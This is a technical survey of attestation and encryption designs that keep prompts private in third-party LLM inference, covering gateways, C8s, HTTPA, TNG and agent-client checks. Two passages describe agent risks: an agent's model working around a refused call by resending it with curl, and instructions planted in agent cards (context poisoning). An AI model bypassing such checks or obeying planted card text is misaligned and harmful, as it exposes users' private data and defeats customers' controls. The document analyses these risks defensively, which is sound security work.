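*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) includes a small test of what such a gateway can read. The researchers put a unique marker string in the prompt, another in the response and a third in the credential for the model provider, then searched the data that reached the gateway's business functions. An ordinary gateway exposed all three markers and a protected path exposed none, although the test covered only the requests and responses captured at the interfaces they had built.

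To the agent's client, an honest load balancer of this kind resembles a relay attack, because both decrypt the client's traffic and keep a separate connection to the guest. What the client concludes depends on the binding value:

- If the evidence covers only a nonce, the load balancer can pass the nonce to the pod and return the evidence. The client accepts it, although the load balancer can read the prompt.
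- If the evidence covers an exported value or a key share, it belongs to the load balancer's connection with the pod. The client finds a mismatch and refuses a legitimate service.
- If the evidence covers the certificate key, the client refuses when the load balancer has a key of its own. It accepts when the operator has installed the same key in the load balancer and the guest, and in that case the check gives false assurance.

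An operator who wants attestation to protect the whole route can keep the traffic encrypted as it passes through the load balancer, move the load balancer into a TEE, or add a layer of encryption that the load balancer can't remove.

### TLS passthrough

TLS passthrough leaves decryption to the guest. Envoy Gateway's *TLS Passthrough* shows how to configure this for one Kubernetes gateway. The gateway forwards each connection to the application that matches the server name in the ClientHello.

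The guide's example creates the private key on an administrator's computer and stores it in a Kubernetes Secret, although the gateway never uses the key. For a confidential pod, the guest should instead generate its own key and get a certificate for it.

Because the client and the guest share one TLS connection, the client can use any of the attested TLS designs described earlier, including TLSLatch. But the load balancer can no longer do anything that requires reading HTTP.

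| Lost function | Reason | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web firewall | The load balancer can't inspect requests for attacks | A firewall inside the guest, which adds to the measured software |
| Routing by path | The path is encrypted | A separate hostname for each service or model |
| Caching | The load balancer can't recognise a repeated request or store a readable reply | A cache inside the guest |
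| Balancing by request | The load balancer picks a pod once per connection | More connections from each client |
| Limits per customer | The API key is encrypted | Limits inside the guest, or cruder ones by IP address |

Losing the cache hardly matters for private prompts, because the company shouldn't store them outside the TEE. Losing the firewall matters more, because the guest's HTTP server now receives unfiltered internet traffic, and a bug there could reveal prompts or the certificate key.

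Balancing by connection works poorly for inference because one prompt may take far longer to answer than another. A client that keeps one connection open to avoid repeated attestation makes the load more uneven, because all its prompts go to the same pod.

If the company offers its models at separate hostnames, such as small.inference.example and large.inference.example, the load balancer can route between them without decrypting the traffic, but anyone watching the network can usually see which model a customer calls. Encrypted Client Hello, a TLS extension, hides the hostname, but then the load balancer can't route on it without the key to decrypt it.

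### An ingress inside a TEE

A company that needs path routing or a firewall can run the ingress in a separate confidential guest. The client verifies the ingress's attestation, and the ingress decrypts the request in protected memory and sends it to a pod over another encrypted connection.

The client usually receives no evidence from the pod behind the ingress. It relies on the ingress to check the pod, so the ingress's code and configuration must refuse unapproved pods. If the ingress forwarded traffic to any address Kubernetes supplied, a cluster administrator could collect prompts by editing the Service. The client's reference values must therefore cover both the proxy program and its rule for accepting pods.

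*C8s*, which Asad, McClurg and Andrade of Confidential.ai published in April 2026, describes a complete system of this kind. It is a design paper and reports no measurements. Its central component is the Certificate Distribution Service (CDS), an attested certificate authority similar in role to Contrast's Coordinator. For inference.example, the system would work as follows:

1. The company starts the CDS in a TEE and appraises its evidence by hand. It then signs a list of permitted measurements and uploads it to the CDS.
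2. A new pod generates a key pair. The CDS sends it a nonce, and the pod returns evidence that covers the public key.
3. The CDS checks the evidence against the list and issues the pod a certificate for traffic inside the cluster.
4. The ingress gets an internal certificate in the same way. For outside callers it generates another key and obtains a public certificate, for instance through ACME.
5. The agent's client downloads the CDS's evidence and a signed manifest of permitted measurements. It appraises the evidence, finds the CDS's public key in it and uses that key to verify the manifest. It can cache the result.
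6. The client opens a TLS connection to the ingress, appraises the ingress's evidence against the manifest and checks that the evidence covers the key in the server's certificate. Then it sends the prompt.
7. The ingress decrypts the prompt, chooses a pod and forwards the prompt only if the pod has a valid certificate from the CDS.

Pod certificates last for hours, compared with a year in Contrast, and a pod has to attest again to renew one. If the company removes a flawed image from the list, pods running it lose access when their certificates expire. C8s has no separate way to revoke a certificate.

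The CDS's signing key exists only in the protected memory of its replicas. Nobody has a recovery secret from which to derive it, unlike Contrast's root key, which the seed share owner can derive. If every replica fails at once, the key is lost, and the company must attest a new CDS, every pod needs a new certificate, and every client must repeat step 5.

The company still decides what goes on the list. The CDS shows callers the current list and the one before it, so a harmful entry would disappear from view after two further updates. *C8s* leaves a full public log to future work.

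The ingress gets its list of pods from the ordinary Kubernetes Service, which administrators can edit. If they add an unattested machine, the connection fails because the machine has no certificate from the CDS. But *C8s* describes holding a valid certificate as the condition for receiving traffic. If the ingress checked nothing else, it could send prompts to the company's billing pod, the same problem that wildcard names cause in Contrast. The ingress should also check the pod's identity in the certificate.

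C8s normally gives each pod its own guest, but it can also put a whole worker machine in one guest. An inference company might choose this because a GPU's protected mode serves only one guest at a time, so pods in separate guests can't share a GPU. For this arrangement, *C8s* says in one passage that traffic stays encrypted until it reaches the pod, but in others that a proxy shared by all the machine's pods decrypts it. With a shared proxy, the prompt stays inside the TEE, but only ordinary Linux isolation separates it from the machine's other pods.

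### The freshness beacon

The C8s ingress reuses its evidence for a period the operator sets, typically a few minutes, instead of generating new evidence for every connection. It includes a signed timestamp, called a freshness beacon, to show how old the evidence is.

1. The ingress asks the CDS for a beacon. The CDS signs the current time T:

`s = Sign("c8s/freshness-beacon/v1" || T)`

2. The ingress obtains new evidence with s as the report data and its TLS public key in another field.
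3. When a client connects, the ingress sends it the evidence, T and s.
4. The client verifies the signature on T, checks that T is recent and confirms that the report data equals s. It also compares the key in the evidence with the key in the server's certificate.

Nobody could have predicted s, so it works like a nonce that all clients can share. The fixed text before T prevents anyone from passing off another CDS signature as a beacon.

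The method depends on the CDS's clock. If the host could set it forward, an attacker could collect beacons dated in the future and use them later to make old evidence look fresh.

Step 2 is also hard to implement as *C8s* describes it. An Ed25519 signature would fill the report data by itself, and *C8s* does not identify the hardware field that would contain the TLS key. An implementer could combine the two values instead:

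`report_data = SHA-512(s || public key)`

The beacon limits the age of the evidence but does not tie it to a connection. As with RA-TLS, someone who has stolen the ingress's certificate key can relay current evidence until the ingress changes its key.

*C8s* also claims its client works in browsers because it needs no TLS extension. But a web page can't check the server's TLS key, so it can't complete step 4. It would have to encrypt the prompt separately, as Tinfoil's browser clients do.

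### Encrypting the request to a key in the guest

A second encryption layer lets the company keep its ordinary load balancer. The load balancer removes the outer TLS layer and forwards the inner ciphertext, which only the guest can decrypt.

The client first needs the guest's public key and evidence that covers it. The load balancer can deliver both, because the client makes the same checks as for an RA-TLS certificate and would detect a change to either. Unlike the key in an RA-TLS certificate, this key encrypts requests. *RATS Key Negotiation Integration*, an IETF draft from April 2026, describes a general version in which a verifier's signed result contains the key and the client uses that result to decide whether to accept the key.

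One common way to encrypt the request is a Diffie-Hellman exchange like the one in TLS. The guest has a secret k and publishes `P = g^k`. The client generates a secret e for this request and sends `E = g^e` with the ciphertext. Both sides can compute

`K = KDF(g^(ke), context)`

where KDF is a function that turns the shared secret into an encryption key. The load balancer has only P and E, which aren't enough to compute K.

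The client then encrypts the prompt under K with authenticated encryption, which lets the guest detect any change. The same operation can authenticate data that the client leaves readable, such as the model's name. The load balancer can then route on the name, but the guest will reject the request if anyone has altered the name.

The load balancer can still delay, discard or repeat a request. A guest that doesn't detect repeats will process the same prompt twice, which matters if the prompt makes the model take an action or costs the customer money.

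Unlike the secret behind a TLS key share, k serves many requests. Someone who records ciphertext at the load balancer and later obtains k can decrypt all of it. A theft therefore exposes less if the guest replaces k often and destroys the old values.

Encryption without attestation doesn't show the client who has the decryption key. Alibaba Cloud's *以加密的方式接入模型推理功能*, a guide to encrypted access for its Model Studio platform, has the client encrypt its input with an AES key and encrypt that key with an RSA public key from the platform. This hides the input on the network, but none of the guide's four steps includes attestation, so the customer has to trust Alibaba about where the RSA private key is.

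If the outside load balancer delivers the web page that encrypts prompts, the load balancer's operator can change the page's code to also send the prompts in plain text. An installed client avoids this as long as it comes from a source the customer trusts.

### Four ways to protect the inner layer

*HTTPA* (King and Wang, Intel, 2021) proposes an attested session on top of HTTPS. The client sends a request with a new HTTP method, ATTEST, and some random bytes. The TEE returns its own random bytes, a public key and evidence that contains the key's fingerprint. The client encrypts a new secret to that key, and both sides derive session keys from the secret and the two sets of random bytes. The client can cache the attestation result for as long as the server permits. Because the TEE reuses its private key, someone who steals it can decrypt earlier sessions they have recorded.

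*HTTPA/2* (King and Wang, 2022) removes this weakness. The TEE generates a new Diffie-Hellman key for each attestation handshake and must destroy it afterwards. The evidence covers the attestation headers in both directions, including the two key shares. An outside gateway can terminate TLS without breaking the link between the evidence and the key shares, because the key exchange happens in HTTP messages.

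HTTPA/2 encrypts only selected parts of a message, so a gateway can use the rest to route requests, cache replies or look for malicious traffic. King and Wang acknowledge that, unlike TLS, this doesn't protect every byte, so the gateway can read any sensitive field the application doesn't select. Each request also includes an identifier that the gateway uses to route it to the intended TEE. The TEE has to check the identifier itself, because the gateway might send the request to the wrong place. A single-use ticket in each request prevents replay, and a code in each reply ties the reply to its request.

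Alibaba Cloud's confidential inference service, Confidential MaaS, keeps ordinary HTTPS to its gateway and adds an encrypted channel between the client and the inference node. According to Gu and colleagues, the attestation evidence covers the node's public key, which the client and node use to set up new key material for each interaction. Customers can build Alibaba's SDK into their application or, to avoid changing the application, run a local proxy.

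In tests of Alibaba's implementation, setting up the first application key took between 5.78 and 10.86 milliseconds. Sending a 64 MB request used 440 to 701 MB of memory in the client's protection software, depending on the operating system, and about 398 MB in the server's. This memory use reflects how Alibaba's implementation buffers and converts data, and a different implementation of the second layer could need less.

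Trusted Network Gateway (TNG) uses two proxies, one beside the client and one in the confidential pod. Inclavare Containers' *TNG* describes it as a way to add attested tunnels to existing applications without modifying them. In TNG's RA-TLS mode, the evidence covers the tunnel's certificate key.

Alibaba Cloud's *Securely Deploy vLLM Inference Services in ACK Heterogeneous Confidential Computing Clusters*, a guide for customers who run their own model servers, describes a deployment with TNG behind a cloud load balancer. A Kubernetes component automatically adds the server-side proxy to the pod. The customer starts the client-side proxy on port 41000 and points the application at it. The client-side proxy has a Trustee server appraise the pod, encrypts the request and sends it inside HTTP, which should let it pass through gateways that handle only HTTP traffic.

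The guide's sample has two weaknesses that matter outside a test. The application finds the proxy through an environment variable, and the model server's address starts with `http://`. If the variable is missing, the application sends its prompt to the load balancer unencrypted, which exposes the prompt even if the server rejects the request. The sample proxy also contacts Trustee over plain HTTP, so an attacker on that route could forge a favourable response unless the proxy verifies a signature on it. Alibaba Cloud recommends HTTPS for Trustee in production.

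Apple runs Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests, on servers with its own chips rather than in customers' virtual machines. The user's device encrypts the secret that protects a request using only the public keys of attested nodes, and the matching private keys stay in those nodes. Apple says that its load balancers receive only the metadata they need for routing, and that a relay run by another company hides the device's IP address.

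Apple's device also checks that Apple has authorised the node. The Alibaba configuration that Gu and colleagues analysed accepts a TEE based on the chip maker's attestation, without requiring such authorisation, which leaves more room to divert traffic to another acceptable TEE. Apple's check prevents this, but users then depend on how Apple controls authorisation.

| Design | Attested key and where it is | When it changes | What an outside gateway can read |
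|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPA, first version | Key in the TEE that decrypts the client's secret | When the server's policy requires | HTTP headers outside the attested session |
| HTTPA/2 | Key-exchange secret in the TEE | At each attestation handshake | Every part the application leaves unencrypted, and the TEE's identifier |
| Confidential MaaS | Root key in the inference node | Periodically | Headers of the outer HTTPS request |
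| TNG | Tunnel's certificate key in the pod | Periodically | Headers of the HTTP requests that carry the tunnel |
| Private Cloud Compute | Request-decryption key in the node | Periodically | Routing metadata |

A gateway that terminates the outer TLS layer can also record the size and timing of each request. If the client puts its API key in an outer header, the gateway can read the key and link requests to a customer without reading any prompt.

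### Encrypting to a pool of guests

When a client encrypts a request to one guest's key, the request must reach that guest. If the guest restarts or the load balancer chooses another, the request fails and the client has to start again with a new key. HTTPA/2 handles this with its identifier. C8s can optionally let any of several guests decrypt the request.

The CDS signs a list of the guests' public keys, which the client verifies and caches. The client encrypts the request body once under a new symmetric key. It then encrypts that key separately to each guest, using the age file-encryption format, and puts the encrypted copies in a header, each with a readable hint such as the guest's hostname.

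`extra header ≈ 64 bytes × number of guests`

For 100 guests, this comes to 6.4 KB. *C8s* calls the overhead negligible, which is true for a long document or an image, but a 1 KB prompt would grow to about 7.4 KB, and long hostnames could add more. The client can instead encrypt to a subset of guests. Encrypting to five adds 320 bytes but leaves the load balancer fewer guests to choose from.

Each machine in the cluster runs a small router. The cloud load balancer sends the request to any machine, and the router there reads the hints. If that machine has a matching guest, the router delivers the request to it. Otherwise, the router forwards the request to the router on a machine that has a matching guest. The routers never decrypt the body. Someone who changed a hint could misdirect a request, but a guest outside the client's chosen group couldn't read it.

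A larger group makes the service more reliable and the prompt easier to steal, because any one of the private keys is enough to decrypt it. Suppose each guest independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking its key. The chance that at least one of n guests leaks would be

`1 − (1 − 0.001)^n`

which is about 0.5% for five guests and 9.5% for 100. A flaw in the shared guest image would affect all of them together, so choosing fewer guests would not help much in that case.

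The client also depends on the CDS for the list. An attacker who stole the CDS's signing key could add their own key to it, and clients would encrypt every later prompt to the attacker as well.

The guest encrypts its reply to a public key that the client includes in the request. That key should be inside the encrypted body, because a load balancer outside the TEE could replace a readable key with its own, read the model's answer, re-encrypt it to the client's key and forward it.

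C8s can also send requests through an Oblivious HTTP relay. The relay receives the client's IP address but can't read the request, and the gateway handles the request without receiving the address. This separation works only if the relay and the gateway don't share records.

### Who can read the request?

All of these designs except Private Cloud Compute require extra client software for the caller to verify anything. Google's *Prompt Encryption SDK Codelab*, for example, uses a Python library on the client and attested TLS code around the model server. With TLS passthrough or an attested ingress, an ordinary HTTPS client can still connect, but it relies on the certificate alone.

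The comparison assumes that the client makes every check and nobody has stolen the guests' keys. It leaves out traffic size and timing, which network operators can record in every design.

| Design | Who can read the body | Who can read metadata | What the client must install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancer decrypts, with or without an attested second hop | The load balancer's operator and the pod | The load balancer's operator, including all HTTP headers | Nothing, but it can't verify who reads the prompt |
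| TLS passthrough | The guest | The load balancer and the network, usually including the server name | An attested TLS client |
| C8s with its default ingress | The ingress and the chosen pod, both in TEEs | The same two for HTTP headers; the network usually learns the server name | The C8s client |
| C8s with pool encryption | Any guest the client encrypted to | The outside load balancer and the routers, including the guests' hostnames | The C8s client with encryption |
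| HTTPA/2 | The TEE for the encrypted parts; gateways for the rest | The gateways | A client that supports HTTPA/2 |
| Confidential MaaS | The inference node | Alibaba's gateway | Alibaba's SDK or local proxy |
| TNG | The confidential pod | Gateways on the route | A local TNG proxy |
| Private Cloud Compute | The Apple nodes to which the device releases the request's secret | Apple's load balancers, for routing metadata | Nothing beyond Apple's operating system |

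## What must an agent's client check on each call?

An agent's client has to refuse to proceed whenever a check fails or returns no result. A browser that finds a problem with a certificate shows a warning and lets a person decide what to do, but an agent that calls inference.example overnight has nobody to ask.

### The checks in order

The pseudocode below requests evidence after the TLS handshake and uses the binding value from the post-handshake proposal by Sardar and colleagues. `require` stops with an error if its condition is false or a value it needs is missing.

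```
open_checked(service):
    policy = signed_policy_for(service)
    require policy.signature_ok and now < policy.expires
    conn = tls13_connect(policy.host, resumption=off, early_data=off)
    on any later error or timeout: close conn and refuse

    # 1. Name
    require conn.certificate is valid for policy.host

    # 2. Evidence signature and revocation
    nonce = random_bytes(32);  asked = now
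    ev = request_evidence(conn, nonce)
    require ev.signature leads to policy.chip_maker_root
    require no key in that chain is revoked
    require ev.firmware meets policy.minimum_firmware

    # 3. Software and machine
    require ev.debug == off
    require (ev.guest_image, ev.pod_config) in policy.approved
    require policy.chips == ANY or ev.chip_id in policy.chips

    # 4. Binding to this connection
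    x = conn.exporter("Attestation", nonce, 32)
    require ev.report_data == SHA-512(conn.server_public_key || x)

    # 5. Freshness
    require now - asked < policy.max_delay
    return checked(conn, service, policy.version, now)

send(service, request):
    policy = signed_policy_for(service)
    require policy.signature_ok and now < policy.expires
    conn = pool.take(service, policy.version, policy.max_age)
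           or open_checked(service)

    # 6. Release
    reply = conn.post(request, redirects=off, retries=off)
    require reply is not a redirect
    return reply
```

The first five checks could run in another order, as long as they all finish before the sixth. Checking the name first takes little work and keeps most unknown endpoints from reaching the code that parses evidence. The binding check comes after the software check because matching report data means little unless approved software filled it in. The nonce is an input to the exported value, so step 4 also shows that the hardware signed after the client chose the nonce. Step 5 only limits the delay. An RA-TLS client would have to check the age of the evidence instead.

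Step 2 needs a current revocation list. If the client can't download one, it can use a cached copy until that copy expires, and must then refuse the call. Continuing without a list would let an attacker with a revoked key succeed by blocking the download. An outage at the chip maker could therefore stop the agent.

Mihalcea and colleagues want attested protocols to allow a graceful fallback for endpoints that don't support attestation, which suits a network where some servers haven't upgraded yet. But an attacker can pose as such an endpoint, so the signed policy should specify, before the client connects, whether a service needs attestation.

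When the client refuses a call, it also produces an error message, and the agent's language model may read the message and try to work around the refusal. An agent that can run shell commands might send the same request with `curl`, which makes none of these checks. The customer can prevent this with a network rule that allows only the checking client to make outside connections.

Some clients will leave the appraisal to a separate verifier. In the interface that Sadri Sinaki and colleagues define for TrustMee's verification components, the expected report data is optional. If the caller omits it, the client must compare the report data in the evidence with the expected value itself. TrustMee can also run verification code that arrives with the evidence. It runs unsigned code too, in a restricted sandbox, and puts the code's hash in the signed result. If the client accepts that result without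 checking who wrote the code, an attacker could supply both the evidence and the code that approves it.

### Where reference values come from

The chip maker vouches for the hardware, but someone else must decide which software is acceptable. If inference.example sent its own list of approved measurements over the connection, a dishonest operator could include whatever software it was running.

| Input | Who can supply it | What protects it |
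|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's root key | The client's publisher | The signature on the client software |
| Revocation lists and firmware status | The chip maker | The chip maker's signature and an expiry date |
| Guest image measurement | The image's publisher, or the customer by building the image from source | The publisher's signature, or the customer's own build process |
| Pod configuration hash | The customer, from deployment files it has reviewed | The customer's signature on the policy |
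| Approved chips, if the policy restricts them | The organisation that houses the machines | That organisation's signature, or a visit to the machines |

The customer's security team can put these values into one signed policy file per service. The file needs a version number, and the client should refuse any version older than the newest it has seen. Otherwise an attacker could send the client an old file that still approves a flawed image.

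The policy can list exact hashes or accept everything a given publisher signs. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues discuss the same choice for verification code. Trusting a publisher avoids an update at every release, but the publisher then decides which versions are acceptable, so the verifier has to enforce expiry and revocation to keep old versions out. With exact hashes, each new release of inference.example stops the agent until the customer approves it. For medical records, that interruption is probably worth accepting.

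TrustMee's verifier also has to choose its policy without relying on the evidence's own label, because a malicious component could label its output as Intel TDX to get the TDX rules. An agent's client should likewise look up the policy under the name of the service it intended to call.

### Valid evidence for the wrong program

On 24 August 2026, Edgeless Systems published advisory GHSA-m2qg-wrxv-h898 for Contrast, titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions". Sardar and colleagues list it as critical, with a score between 9.0 and 10.0. They credit the finding to Markus Rudy and, independently, to Songbo Bu and Muhammad Usama Sardar.

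Contrast's Coordinator admits a pod if the evidence contains an approved hash of the pod's configuration, which includes a generated policy. The hash shows that nobody has tampered with the policy. Edgeless Systems also concludes in its documentation that the workload therefore matches expectations, but this requires the policy to reject every other workload, which it failed to do according to the advisory's title.

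A host operator could therefore leave the policy for inference.example unchanged and have the guest start a different image that the policy fails to reject. The hardware would still sign the expected hash, and the Coordinator would issue a certificate. The agent's client could then correctly tie the evidence to its connection and still send the prompt to the wrong program.

Sardar and colleagues count this advisory among the flaws of attestation during the handshake but, judging by its title, the fault lies in the generated policy. Evidence requested after the handshake would contain the same hash and mislead the client in the same way, so the advisory doesn't support their argument against attestation during the handshake.

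Other policies have had similar gaps. OSV's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026) describes a flaw, scored 8.1, in how Contrast's generated policies checked file copying. A malicious process on the host could use symbolic links to write anywhere in the guest's root filesystem. Huber's *CVE-2026-77176* (2026) announced a flaw in genpolicy, Kata Containers' policy generator, four days before the August advisory for Contrast. Genpolicy validated mounts and storage too weakly, so a malicious host operator could mount container files over sensitive locations or supply their own content.

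Installing a corrected generator doesn't change the policies that the old one produced. The company has to regenerate them, and the customer has to remove the old hashes from its signed policy, because the hardware will keep signing evidence for them.

TrustMee's component for Kata policies could make this easier. Besides listing what a policy permits, it compares a hash of the policy's fixed rules, which many deployments share, with an approved list. If those rules have a flaw, removing their hash from the list flags every policy built on them. The component only reports `approved_rule_template: false` for such a policy and leaves the decision to the final appraisal, so the client's appraisal policy must require the value to be true.

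A matching hash also covers only part of the cluster. Contrast's generator considers only ConfigMaps, Secrets and the resources that create pods. An administrator can therefore change a Service, and so the route to a pod, without changing the hash.

### Redirects, pools, replicas and proxies

When a server answers a request with status 307 or 308 and a new address, many HTTP libraries automatically resend the request, including its body, to that address. If inference.example redirected the agent to another host, the medical records would travel over a connection that nobody had checked. The redirect could also expose API keys, because some libraries remove the standard authorisation header when the host changes but keep custom headers. When TLS ends inside the guest, the redirect comes from approved software, but a bug there could let an outsider choose the address. The client should switch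 off automatic redirects and treat the new address as a new service with its own policy.

Libraries also keep a pool of open connections. They open a new connection when the existing ones are busy, and may retry a failed request on a new one. A program that attests the server once at start-up and then sends its requests through such a library has checked only one of many connections. The pseudocode avoids this by making the checks part of opening a connection, so the pool never contains an unchecked one.

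The pool also has to keep services apart. Under HTTP/2, a library may use one connection for two hostnames if the certificate covers both and both lead to the same server. A request for a billing service could then travel on a connection the client had approved for the model server. The client can prevent this by storing each connection under the service's name and policy version.

The binding value determines whether a new connection needs new evidence. An RA-TLS client can compare the server's key with one it has already appraised and, if they match, accept the key until the appraisal expires. If the evidence covers an exported value, the client has to request new evidence for each connection.

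Replicas make reconnection more frequent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, removed protocol-level sessions in its July 2026 revision. According to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), a server that once needed sticky sessions, which keep a client on one machine, can now run behind a plain round-robin load balancer. A load balancer that passes TLS through still sends every request on a connection to the same pod, but one that decrypts TLS can send two consecutive tool calls to different pods, and evidence from the first pod does not verify the second. In that case, the client has to encrypt to attested keys or rely on an attested authority that vouches for every replica.

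Because there is no session, a strict client can drop a replica that fails the checks and try another without losing any protocol-level state.

Encrypting only the body of an MCP request leaves some of its contents readable. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, clients copy selected body fields into HTTP headers so that load balancers and gateways can route and inspect requests.

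A proxy on the agent's network may forward the encrypted connection without decrypting it, which affects none of the checks. An inspecting proxy decrypts the connection. The customer's IT department installs the proxy's root certificate on its machines, and the proxy then creates a certificate for inference.example whenever the agent connects. The name check passes, but step 4 fails, as it does with a load balancer that decrypts. The client is right to refuse, since the proxy would read the medical records. The IT department can exempt inference.example from inspection. If the customer decides to trust the proxy instead, the signed policy should record that exception, and the client should not claim end-to-end protection.

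Attestation evidence can go out of date while a connection stays open, even if the connection never moves, so the pseudocode gives pooled connections a maximum age. Mihalcea and colleagues concede that repeated checks shorten the period in which a change could go unnoticed but can't eliminate it.

### Addresses from agent cards and tool listings

Agents increasingly learn at run time which service to call. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different vendors give each other tasks. Each agent publishes a card that lists its capabilities, address and the authentication it expects.

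A2A's rules for identifying a server cover its name but not the software it runs. An earlier version of the specification requires HTTPS in production but only recommends ("should") that clients check the server's certificate against trusted certification authorities.

MCP's July 2026 release tightened authorisation and standardised request tracing across systems. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) points out that authorisation determines whether a client may make a call, while a trace contains what the operator's system reported. Neither gives proof to an outsider who distrusts the operator. Siddique calls such proof the natural next thing to build, so for now developers have to add attestation to MCP separately.

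The address in an agent's card may be false. The Agentic AI Foundation describes "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the URL. AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for an agent framework, recommends a signature from a key that the client already trusts. The signature stays with the card when a client caches it or a registry passes it on. An old card can therefore remain valid after the company has given up the address in it, so the client should also limit the age of the cards it accepts.

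Attestation doesn't replace the signature, because an attacker's own copy of the same software would pass the software check. If the client also takes its reference values from the card, the attacker can run any software and still pass. A card should therefore only select among services for which the customer has already signed a policy.

The descriptions in a card can also contain instructions aimed at the client's language model, an attack that the Agentic AI Foundation calls context poisoning. The policy lookup must therefore run in ordinary code that the model can't change.

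A2A adds a difficulty because its specification covers "potentially opaque" agents, which cooperate without access to each other's internals. A caller can't interpret the measurement of software that nobody outside the vendor has seen. The caller could accept a measurement the vendor has signed, but would learn only that the vendor released that build.

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) extends its relay findings to traffic between agents and between an agent and its orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks. Each of those connections needs its own check. If the inference.example agent checks an orchestrator's attestation and the orchestrator then passes the records to a second agent, the first agent has not verified the second.

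### Proof about the calling agent

A service may also want evidence from its caller. For example, Mihalcea and colleagues want an agent to present fresh evidence before it starts a payment or changes a configuration over an existing connection. That evidence would be tied to the connection and cover the agent's current capabilities, policy and permissions.

In mutual attestation, each end presents evidence and checks the other's. If the agent runs in its own guest, the service can check it by the same procedure, withholding the payment until the agent's evidence passes. That evidence may also identify the caller's hardware precisely enough to track it across services, which Mihalcea and colleagues list as a privacy risk.

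Attesting the caller is harder when only part of it runs in a TEE. An SGX enclave can produce valid evidence even when a malicious program on the same machine is calling it and changing its inputs. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, address this problem by attesting the calling program too. Their design adds a trusted background program, the Attester Daemon, and uses the machine's TPM:

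1. The server sends a nonce in its part of the TLS handshake. The enclave passes it to the daemon through the untrusted program.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and the measurements of the firmware, kernel and daemon. The daemon also hashes the calling program's code and combines the result with the nonce.
3. The daemon has an enclave of its own encrypt the nonce under a key that depends on the machine and on who signed the enclave.
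4. The first enclave encrypts the same nonce and compares the results. If the untrusted program had obtained the evidence from another machine, the keys would differ.
5. The first enclave puts the evidence in its client certificate, and the server compares it with reference values that an administrator stored beforehand.

Sasaki and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, and found no replay, forgery or relay between machines. They modeled TLS as a secure channel, so this result doesn't cover attacks on the link between the evidence and the connection. The certificate covers the client's public key and the server's nonce but no key share, so a relay with a stolen private key might still work.

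The median handshake took 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 for ordinary TLS. That is too slow to repeat for every tool call, though a client could make many calls over one long connection. The design also requires trust in the Linux kernel, which SGX normally doesn't require, and it doesn't cover attackers who exploit a flaw in the kernel or the daemon.

A hash of an AI agent's program leaves out much of what determines the agent's behaviour, because the same code can act differently with another model, prompt or set of tools. Sardar and colleagues argue that a service also needs to know whether the agent has the authority to act, who is responsible for it and whether anyone can intervene. They treat successful attestation as one input to that judgment.

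### An attested container that forwards the prompt

Suppose the confidential pod behind inference.example contains a small gateway program, and the model runs on an ordinary server elsewhere. The gateway decrypts each prompt inside the TEE and sends it to that server in plain text, so the server's operator can read the medical records. The agent's client has still reached exactly the endpoint it checked, with the right name, genuine hardware, the approved program and evidence tied to its own connection.

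cMCP, an open-source gateway that Siddique describes, has a boundary of this kind, which Siddique states openly. It runs inside a TEE, checks each tool call against a measured policy and produces a signed record of the decision. The record covers the gateway but not the tool server behind it, and Siddique lists attestation of the tool server as future work. By default, cMCP signs one record per session, and an operator who wants one for each call has to configure it.

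The client can't tell from the answers whether the program forwards prompts to an ordinary machine, because the same model would give the same kind of answer there. Whoever approves the reference values therefore has to establish where the program sends the prompt. Either the model must run inside the guest, or the gateway must attest the next server and refuse to send anything if attestation fails. As with an attested ingress, giving the next server a fixed address isn't enough, because administrators control the route to it.

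The reviewer also has to look for less obvious ways that prompts can leak. A program that writes prompts to its log exposes them if the policy lets the host read container output. A setting that the program downloads after it starts could change where prompts are sent without changing any measurement. If the model uses a GPU, the guest has to attest the GPU as well, or the prompt may leave protected memory on its way there. A measured firewall rule that blocks all other outgoing connections would greatly shorten the network part of this review, because the reviewer could check the rule instead of every line of code that might open a connection.
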